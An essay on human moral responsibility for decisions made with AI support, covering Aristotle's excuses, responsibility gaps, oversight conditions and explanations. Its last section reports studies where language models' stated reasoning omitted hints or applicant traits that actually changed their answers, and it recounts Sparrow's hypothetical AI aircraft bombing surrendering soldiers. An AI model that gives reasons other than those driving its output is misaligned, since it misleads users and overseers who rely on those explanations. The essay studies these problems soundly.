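# Human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions: what users must know and control

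## What does it take to be responsible for a decision?

Many people now make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). A radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's estimate of whether it shows cancer. A recruiter reviews applications that software has already scored, and a judge may see a computed estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Software that recommends or scores while a person formally decides is called a decision support system. Its user is the person who makes, approves or delegates the decision. When a decision turns out badly, the people it affects usually expect the user to answer for it.

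Whether that expectation is fair depends on what responsibility requires. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is responsible for what she did only if she had control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing. AI can make both conditions harder to meet. The user may have no way to find out why the system made its recommendation, and her approval may have little effect on the outcome.

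### Two excuses

The two requirements correspond to two excuses. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon or sometimes pity involuntary ones. He held that an act is involuntary when it is done under compulsion or because of ignorance.

For Aristotle, an act is compelled only when its cause lies outside the person and she contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Nobody would throw cargo overboard in calm weather, but a sailor who does so in a storm moves his own limbs and accepts the loss to save the crew, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to a voluntary one. A clerk who follows a software recommendation because her manager dislikes exceptions is more like the sailor than the man in the wind, because the act is still hers even if she has a good reason to give in.

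Ignorance excuses a person only if it concerns the particular circumstances. Aristotle's examples include a man who sets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone who gives a person a drink to save him but kills him instead. Ignorance of how one ought to behave is no excuse, since people blame each other for that ignorance.

Aristotle then reversed these excuses to define a voluntary act as one that originates in the agent, who is aware of the particular circumstances. The first half became the control condition, which requires that the act or outcome depended in the right way on the person's own agency, and the second became the epistemic condition (from the Greek word for knowledge). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary for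 praise or blame and the two together as sufficient.

How much control is enough is a matter of dispute. Some philosophers require that the person could have done otherwise, while others ask only that the act came from her own capacity to respond to reasons, which they call guidance control. As for the epistemic condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things of which a person may need to be aware, using the case of John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems, he must have been aware

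- that he was starting a treadmill with someone on it (the action);
- that this was wrong, or at least that it had the features that made it wrong (its moral significance);
- that someone might get hurt (the consequences);
- that he could have left the button alone (the alternatives).

Critics dispute each item. For instance, writers disagree about whether John must have foreseen a broken arm or only some injury, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

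The condition requires slightly less than knowledge. In a case of Gideon Rosen's, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic that he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman correctly believes that he has arsenic, but his grounds are too poor for him to know it, and he is no less to blame for that. Partly because of such cases, writers on the subject tend to refer to awareness or true belief instead, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. Likewise, a user who believes, correctly but on thin evidence, that a hiring tool is biased cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not strictly know.

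The line between the epistemic condition and the control condition is not entirely clear either. The orthodox view keeps them distinct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list several philosophers who regard the epistemic condition as part of control. This view is understandable, since someone who has a stop button but doesn't know what it does has little control.

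### Several meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about AI are difficult partly because a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

In the weakest sense, being responsible for something means causing it. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion is causally responsible for the explosion. But if she had no reason to expect it, her moral responsibility is in doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* points out. Young children often cause harm, and few people think them morally responsible for it.

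Answerability is the position of someone whom others can properly ask for her reasons. If her reasons were bad, regret is the fitting response on her part. Blameworthiness goes further: the person is a fitting target of resentment, anger or sanction. Many authors call this second notion accountability, and it is the one that concerns Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They allow that someone could be answerable without being accountable. An official might owe an applicant an explanation, and owe her regret once the explanation proves weak, without deserving punishment. (Usage varies a good deal here. Some philosophers use "answerability" for a view on which a person is open to blame for whatever reflects her own evaluative judgments.)

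Finally, "responsible" can refer to the duties of a role. When people call a personnel manager "responsible for hiring", they mostly mean that hiring is her job. Such duties concern what she ought to do, whereas blame concerns what she has already done. Failing in a duty is one of the most common reasons for blame, but an organisation can assign a duty without providing what the person needs to fulfil it. Suppose that a hospital appoints a doctor to check every output of a diagnostic program and schedules ten seconds for each. She has the duty as soon as she is appointed, but that is not enough to determine whether she deserves blame for the errors she misses.

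### Ignorance that is one's own fault

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. Aristotle noted that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober and his drunkenness caused his ignorance. They also punished people whose ignorance came from carelessness, because they assumed people could take care.

Philosophers now distinguish between direct and indirect responsibility. Someone is directly responsible for an act if she meets the conditions for responsibility when she acts. She is indirectly responsible if she doesn't meet them then because of an earlier fault of her own. Suppose John mistook the treadmill button for a light switch. He did not know what he was doing, so he is not directly to blame for injuring Mary's arm. But suppose he also works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a conspicuous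 warning sign above the button. Then his ignorance is culpable, and most philosophers would say he is indirectly to blame for the injury.

Philosophers disagree about how far back blame can be traced in this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of their argument, Michael Zimmerman and Rosen start from the premise that John is to blame for what he did in ignorance only if he is to blame for the ignorance. People cannot choose what to believe, so blame for ignorance has to rest on some earlier act, such as discarding the booklet. But John is to blame for that act only if he was aware at the time that it was wrong. If he was not, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on. The chain ends only when it reaches something he did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he should not. Such acts are probably rare and hard for others to identify.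 If the argument is sound, much everyday blame for ignorant wrongdoing is unwarranted.

Most philosophers think this argument fails, though they disagree about which step to reject. Some hold that a belief at the back of one's mind that the act is wrong is enough for blame, or an awareness that it might well be. William FitzPatrick finds fault with the person's habits of inquiry. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes his methods are permissible. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is culpable for his ignorance if it results from arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity and he could reasonably have done better. Neil Levy replies that Potter doesn't see these traits as vices, so he has no reason from his own point of view to change, and it is unreasonable to expect him to.

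The disagreement has practical consequences for users of AI. A user might skip the documentation on a system's known errors out of laziness and never consider that this could be wrong. On the Zimmerman–Rosen view, she has an excuse for the bad decisions that follow. On FitzPatrick's view, she has no excuse if she could fairly have been expected to read the documentation, and Aristotle's lawmakers would have agreed.

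### The light switch and the job application

A person can know what she is doing in one respect but not in another. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who flips a switch to turn on the light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are all descriptions of the same action. Following the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for actions "under a description". The person can be responsible for turning on the light because she was in a position to know she was doing that, but she is not directly responsible for electrocuting her neighbour because she was in no position to know it. On their version of the epistemic condition, an agent is morally responsible for a decision only if she has sufficient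 epistemic access to it, which means at least that she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions.

They don't settle which descriptions are relevant, but they suggest that it depends partly on the person's role. That seems right, since we don't expect someone flipping a light switch to inspect the neighbour's wiring, but a hiring manager should care whether a rejection is discriminatory.

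Their main example concerns such a manager. Herbert works in human resources and decides which applicants remain under consideration for an important management position. He made these decisions competently before his company introduced a decision support system, and the final decision is still his. The system recommends excluding April, a Black woman, and Herbert excludes her because of that recommendation. He does not know that the recommendation results from the system's bias against Black female applicants. The system does not explain its outputs, and it is accredited, so he has good grounds for believing that it has no such defect. The accreditation removes the suspicion that his ignorance is his own fault.

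In a second version, Herbert has read the ten leading applications himself and placed April among his top three. She has more relevant work experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep her in the running. The system's list of three leaves her out, again without explanation. Herbert knows that an accredited system can still have hidden bugs or biases.

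In the first version, Herbert's decision plainly contributed to April's exclusion, and he knew he was rejecting her application. It is unclear whether he is also responsible for that act under the description "discriminating against April". If nobody is, the case contains what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Four conditions for overseeing an AI system

An employer who wants to know whether Herbert is in a position to do his job needs something more specific than the abstract philosophical conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. It treats mitigating risk as the main purpose of oversight and lists four things a person must have to achieve that.

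The person needs causal power, which is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. With a factory robot, she may need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that she can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. A broken stop button or an override that the organisation ignores by default does not count, because it only seems to make a difference. An option still counts if it is unattractive, for example because using it would halt a whole production line.

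A person has epistemic access when she knows enough about the decision situation to do her job, even if her knowledge is incomplete. She needs to know what the system is doing, what might go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would do. Sometimes she also needs to know about social norms, because she could not recognise certain risks without that knowledge.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can dull work. If watching over a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of her own. A reflex can be compatible with self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that a worker who slams the stop button a split second before a robot would have injured someone has made a real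 decision.

The last condition is fitting intentions. The overseer must want to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests involved. A racist overseeing an admissions system might have all the power, knowledge and self-control needed, and use them to overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility, and that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. The racist overseer in that example is therefore fully responsible for what he does, but useless as a safeguard. In older terms, epistemic access is the epistemic condition, while causal power and self-control are two parts of the control condition. Causal power is the ability to change things in the world, and self-control is the ability to govern one's own actions.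 Separating the two is useful because they need different remedies, since a better override button doesn't make an operator less exhausted.

Sterz and colleagues base this account of responsibility on features that most existing accounts share. They do not defend it at length, and they warn against using it as a blueprint for legal definitions. One attraction of the account is that it covers an overseer who could have stopped a harm but did nothing, because it requires the power to make a difference. Another is that it allows several people to be responsible for the same risk, such as an overseer and the organisation's decision-maker who put the system into use. Its treatment of culpable ignorance is less satisfactory. Read strictly, it implies that an overseer who lacks epistemic access because she skipped her training is not responsible, at least for the harm itself, and one has to appeal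 to indirect responsibility to hold her responsible. The words "sufficient" and "fitting" are also deliberately vague, since a film recommendation and a cancer diagnosis require different amounts of knowledge.

Of the conditions on the list, Herbert has causal power, because he can keep April in the running. Nothing in the story suggests that he lacks self-control or good intentions, so the problem with his position is his epistemic access.

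There is some evidence that people's sense of their own responsibility follows similar lines. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Sterz, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system could grey out some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in the other groups, but having two, four or six made no significant difference. Those with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable, although everyone saw the same six actions. The participants were not trained operators, nothing real was at stake, and the questionnaire measured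 only how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were.

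## Why might no one be responsible for a decision made with AI?

Herbert did not know that his company's system was biased against Black women, so he may not be responsible for discriminating against April. The people who developed, accredited or bought the system might be responsible instead, but perhaps none of them knew about the bias either. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that machines that learn will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

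### Matthias's argument

Whoever controls an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias suggests that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do in normal use and so lets her predict the results of her actions. For simple objects, common knowledge replaces the manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

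Sometimes nobody is responsible even when the machine is ordinary. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias would not blame the technician or anyone else. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

Suppose that the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and avoids ground that looks similar to the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole too. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its route partly from data it collected after landing. Matthias describes a similar problem with a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour,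 and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

In numbered steps, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had sufficient knowledge of what would happen and control over it, or lacked them through her own fault.
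2. A machine that learns can cause harm that its makers could neither foresee nor control.
3. Its operators can be in the same position.
4. Sometimes nobody is at fault for this, and nobody else had the missing knowledge and control.
5. So for some harms that learning machines cause, no one is responsible.

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers have lost control in stages. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct every error. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between simple units, and people can discover what it has learned only by running test cases. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and may continue to do so while people use it. Errors are then part of how it works, and earlier tests may reveal little about its current behaviour.

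Many decision support systems, unlike the Mars vehicle, stop learning before anyone uses them. The argument is weaker for these systems but still applies, because nobody can test every case in advance. Baum and colleagues point out that even a thoroughly tested and generally reliable system can go wrong when features of a situation combine in an unusual way.

The third premise rests on the limits of supervision. An operator cannot check a machine that has information she lacks, and she cannot keep up with one that handles too many variables too quickly, such as a system controlling 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

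The fourth premise seems easiest to doubt in practice, since failures of AI systems often involve carelessness somewhere. Matthias himself allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without proper warnings. A responsibility gap therefore arises only where everyone involved took reasonable care.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction or mistaken identity. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

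Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They are also not responsible if the weapon has learned so much from experience that its choices no longer reflect their work, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold him responsible for its choice. The machine can be responsible only if it could be appropriate to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Dismantling the aircraft might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would not punish anyone. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too immature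 to be responsible for them.

He adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. A war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because to kill people without accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and why they happened. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to adapt its morality and law to them.

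Sparrow argues that a commander escapes responsibility only if the weapon really makes its own decisions, though he admits that he cannot say precisely what this involves. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, he concedes, its commander is like an officer who orders long-range artillery fire and accepts the risk that shells will land off target. A program that scores job applications does not make its own decisions in this sense, so on Sparrow's reasoning a company that uses one looks more like the artillery officer. Any case for a responsibility gap there has to rest on Matthias's argument about knowledge and control.

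### Is choosing the system enough?

Some philosophers also apply the artillery comparison to autonomous weapons, and so deny the third premise. A commander may have no control over the weapon after launch, but she can prevent the harm by not launching it, and she knows that launching it is risky. On this view, she needs control over whether harm occurs, and she can have that without controlling each step that leads to it. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), worries less about machines acquiring moral standing than about commanders using them as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment.

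The reply also applies to civilian work. Someone at Herbert's company decided to buy the hiring system and could have decided not to. But Baum and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which this may not be enough.

In one case, nobody could have foreseen the output. Developers often cannot test a system for bias based on a trait such as sexual orientation, because their data do not record it. The overall statistics may also look fine even though the system puts women at a disadvantage. Everyone who built, accredited or bought the system may therefore have been unaware, through no fault of their own, of what it would do to April.

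A defender of the reply could say that the buyer at least knew the system would make some mistakes. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge doesn't help assign responsibility, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against a failure. This seems too quick, because the artillery officer is responsible for taking the risk even though he has no guarantee either and doesn't know which shell will stray.

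A more serious difficulty is that the buyer may have foreseen the wrong kind of mistake. Any hiring method will turn away some good candidates, and she could be responsible for those rejections as a group. But she may not be responsible for discrimination she had no reason to expect. How often employers have this excuse depends on what people already know about such systems. Bias in hiring software is now a familiar problem, so an employer who never asked about it would struggle to claim she couldn't have foreseen it. She would have a better excuse if she had asked, tested the system as well as anyone could and still missed an unusual pattern.

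Suppose, in the other case, that a company uses the best hiring system anyone could have built. It is less biased than any possible alternative and much better overall than a human decision-maker, but in rare cases it still puts Black queer women from poor backgrounds at a disadvantage. If the company knows this, it has both knowledge and control, since it could refuse to use the system. But refusing would lead to more unfair decisions. Baum and colleagues conclude that the developers and the company have done nothing wrong, so nobody can blame them.

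I don't want to say that nobody is responsible in any sense.

The company chose the system and can explain its choice, so it is answerable for using it. But if the explanation is good, April still has nobody to blame for her exclusion. Careless buyers are responsible for the risks they took, so the reply does more to close the responsibility gap in their case than when the buyer was careful and the choice was justified.

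Another reply is that AI creates no distinctive gap. Daniel Tigard called a 2021 article *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which leaves little doubt about his verdict. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) contains an argument that the supposed AI gap reduces either to the problem of many hands, the old difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contribute to a harm, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. On that view, the second premise puts too much weight on learning. This may be right about where the problem comes from, but it would not give April anyone to blame. (Other philosophers reject the first premise, or accept the conclusion and deny that it need be a problem.)

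### Four different gaps

This section has so far mostly discussed cases where no one is to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats this as only one of four gaps, which have different causes and can arise even with systems that do not learn.

They call the first a culpability gap, which occurs when people contribute to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. For example, a driver may rely on an automated driving system that draws on data from other drivers. One company made the car, others supplied the software, and public agencies set the standards and license the drivers. A crash may be avoidable in principle even though no one involved could have predicted or prevented it alone.

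A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. For instance, a doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is correct and the doctor has done nothing blameworthy. Moral accountability in this sense is closer to answerability than to blameworthiness.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Caseworkers used to have considerable discretion over the citizens they dealt with. Decision-making software has shifted much of this discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public seldom sees and who may be employed by a private company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not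 say why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had failed.

The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals before anything goes wrong. People may fail in this duty because they do not recognise it, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. For example, soldiers with a new AI-based weapon may know that they must obey international law but still use the weapon illegally if their training was poor or they cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

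These differences matter when someone proposes a remedy. Better explanations might help the doctor talk to her patient, but they would do little for a soldier who already knows an order is illegal. Making car manufacturers pay for every crash would compensate the victims without showing that anyone was to blame.

### Why a gap would matter

Matthias was content to treat the loss of the first Mars vehicle as an accident. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for treating April's exclusion differently, one about incentives and one about justice.

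If Herbert can be blamed for a discriminatory decision, he has a reason to think carefully before following a recommendation, which may lead to better hiring decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that people who design, regulate or operate a system have less reason to work for safety the more easily they can avoid blame.

Baum and colleagues argue that the developer's incentives are not enough, because if only the developer can be blamed, many companies could use its product carelessly and have nothing to worry about as long as it stays on the market. Punishment can motivate people whether or not they are responsible, but many people would find it unacceptable to punish someone who could not have known better. It may also achieve little, because fear of blame will not enable someone to recognise a biased recommendation. The argument from incentives therefore supports giving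 users the knowledge they need as well as making them responsible.

The argument from justice starts by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame for the harm either of them suffered. Yet their situations seem different, because no human was involved in harming Berta, while many people helped to set up and use the system that excluded April. Baum and colleagues think April should be able to direct her anger at someone who deserves it, and to demand that this person admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

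Baum and colleagues argue that a victim of discrimination like April should be able to resent the person who wronged her and call for blame. They accept that it would help if someone answerable gave the reasons for the decision, admitted that they were bad and regretted it. They also acknowledge that whether she is owed more than such an explanation is open to further debate.

The objection is more persuasive when nobody was at fault. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver must not dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, but once it is clear that he took proper care, it can be enough to say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. He might also acknowledge his part in the death or apologise. If everyone behind the hiring system was equally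 careful, resenting any of them would be unfair, so it is hard to see why April should be owed more than the child's family.

The argument from justice gives organisations a reason to arrange their decisions so that somebody can be blamed, but it does not prove that somebody is to blame in such a case. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), goes further and argues that the idea of a responsibility gap rules out indifference to it, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. Even if he is right about the words, that does not settle how bad a given gap is. Baum and colleagues themselves would tolerate one in film recommendations, where little is at stake, and perhaps in self-driving cars, if the cars were clearly safer than human drivers and critical situations left no time to hand over control.

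### Giving a person the final decision

Baum and colleagues propose keeping a human in the loop for most important decisions, where the system only makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. Because she sees the recommendation in the particular case and can reject it, she is a candidate for direct responsibility. There is no such candidate when a fully automated system excludes an applicant. She is also easy to find, whereas an investigation of the developers and suppliers might never identify anyone.

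The person who is easiest to identify is not necessarily the one responsible. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was supposed to intervene in an emergency. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most obvious candidate for responsibility, but not the only one. If a company can blame an operator whenever something goes wrong, it may be tempted to appoint one for that purpose.

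Matthias had already considered human checking and rejected it. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to check it, he argued, nobody would need the machine. This objection is good where no expert is available or there is no time to consult one, but it is weaker in an office like Herbert's, where a competent person made the decisions before the office had the system.

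Sparrow's doubt applies even when a competent person is present. He thought that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he also described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar and other sensor data into icons marking friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but has to rely on the icons. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for the consequences if the icons are wrong. Baum and colleagues agree that making the final decision is not enough, because the person must also have access to an explanation of the system's recommendation.

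## What must a user know about an AI recommendation?

Baum and colleagues give two arguments that Herbert needs an explanation of the recommendation. One applies if he simply follows the system, and the other applies if he has already formed a different view of April.

### Following a recommendation blindly

When Herbert simply follows the system, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is directly responsible for a decision under a certain description only if she is in a position to know that the description fits it.
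2. Whether Herbert discriminates against April by following the recommendation depends on what led the system to make it.
3. Herbert has no access to that.
4. So he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, and he is not directly responsible for doing so.
5. Given the accreditation, his ignorance is not his own fault, so he is not indirectly responsible either.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If April's application were weak, Herbert would send her the same rejection letter, and nobody would have wronged her. He can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the rejection is fair or discriminatory, because that depends on what caused the recommendation.

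An explanation would help most if the system used April's race and gender directly. More often, a biased system uses details that correlate with race, such as her college, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues think Herbert should become suspicious if he learns that these details were decisive. He may realise that the college is historically Black, or that most people in the neighbourhood are Black. He could then check whether the system gives similar ratings to applicants with similar profiles. Even if he remained unsure, he could know that following the recommendation might well be discriminatory.

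This assumes that Herbert knows something about colleges and neighbourhoods, and that he has heard of software discriminating in this roundabout way. If he hasn't, he may see nothing odd in the explanation. Baum and colleagues suggest that someone else may then be indirectly responsible for failing to prepare him for his job.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

In the other version of the story, the system leaves April out although Herbert had put her in his top three. A bug or a bias could explain this, or the system may have detected a pattern that he missed. Baum and colleagues imagine that applicants with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs, so strengths that would each count in her favour count against her when combined.

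Herbert can't tell which of these is true. His own reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can't weigh them against reasons he can't see. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or excludes her. He can't tell whether he would wrong her by excluding her or harm the company by keeping her. They add that even if he wanted to sabotage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know which choice would do it. They therefore hold that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

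Baum and colleagues argue that unexplained recommendations are a problem even if such disagreements are rare. If Herbert agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, the recommendation makes no difference to what he does, and the company doesn't need both him and the system. If he disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but without an explanation it takes away his grounds for deciding and so undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

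"Pointless" seems too strong. If the system disagrees with Herbert without explaining why, he might reread April's file and notice a gap in her employment history. The system would then have helped him, and he would be basing his decision on a reason he could see. The dilemma remains only if he rereads the file and finds nothing.

Another objection is that Herbert could side with whichever has the better track record, himself or the system. Baum and colleagues concede that this lessens the problem where it is possible. But the two records may be equally good, and in hiring a record is hard to establish, partly because a company seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

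Herbert might also compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Keeping a weak candidate in the running may mean one more interview for the company, whereas excluding a strong one because of her race is a serious wrong. That gives him a reason to keep April even if he has no idea who is right, so his choice need not be arbitrary. The comparison helps less if there are only three interview places and April would take someone else's.

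### Reason explanations

Baum and colleagues want the system to provide what they call reason explanations, which give its motivating reasons. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acted on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. If someone eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron, that supposed fact is her motivating reason, even though, according to Baum and colleagues, she is mistaken. Software needn't have beliefs to have motivating reasons in their sense, because they use the term loosely for any information that played the right part in producing the output.

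An explanation has to give the system's motivating reasons, meaning the factors that actually led to its recommendation, because systems make mistakes. Suppose the system excluded April because of her college, but the explanation cites her limited work experience. Even if her experience is limited, Herbert hasn't learned why the system excluded her. He would check her employment history, find the claim correct and become more confident in a discriminatory decision. An explanation can leave out minor factors, as explanations of human actions usually do, but it can't replace the real reasons with more respectable ones.

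With such an explanation, Herbert could find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about how to evaluate them. If the system's data understate April's work experience, he can correct them from her CV. To illustrate the second kind of disagreement, Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts the Yale degree in her favour and treats the bribe as a sign of poor moral integrity. Herbert, who in this variant is a man of low moral character, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

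An explanation has to include the role and weight of each reason to show him where he and the system differ. It would be less useful if it told him only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe. He couldn't tell whether the bribe merely cancelled the value of her degree, which he accepts, or also counted against her, which he doesn't. Once he knows, he can follow the recommendation or reject it, and he will be responsible either way. He will also be answerable, because he can cite the reasons he thought justified his decision.

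Modern systems may be unable to supply such explanations. A neural network may not go through anything like reasoning steps, and if it does, the steps may be spread across a vast number of numerical values or be too complicated for people to follow. Baum and colleagues reply that explanations of human behaviour also simplify a complicated process, and that a simpler model can imitate the system for cases close to the one in question. A method called LIME does this. If it highlights the snow in a photograph that a program has labelled "wolf", the user learns that the program was responding to the background. But the imitation is only approximate, so a user who relies on it needs some assurance that it has identified the right cause.

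### Do language models give their real reasons?

Large language models seem to offer an easier solution, since they can give reasons in ordinary sentences. Many also produce step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it the same exam question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, the earlier study found the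 hint acknowledged only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful passages tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so users shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, which suggests that unfaithfulness is not inevitable. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the rate was only 53.9%. Recruiters could easily give such a hint by accident, for example by mentioning a favourite candidate in the prompt.

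These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. He also found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes this kind of acknowledgement, which requires only that the words appear, from faithfulness. Still, a user who sees only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

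Exam questions with planted hints are very different from Herbert's job. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan applications and university admissions. They compared the models' decisions on pairs of applications that were meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's name. They counted the difference as a hidden influence if it shifted the decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

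They found hidden influences in every model. In one pair of loan applications, the financial details were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone reading either response on its own would see an ordinary financial judgment. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

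All the hidden gender and race biases in this study favoured women and minority applicants, so they would have helped April. Other systems have the opposite bias. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes Wilson and Caliskan's audit of three models that match CVs to job descriptions. Names associated with white men did better than names associated with Black men in all 27 comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues found only small hidden effects in hiring, mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and they acknowledge that some of their pairs may have differed in more than the intended way. Their results matter for Herbert because the stated reasons did not reveal the bias, regardless of which group it favoured.

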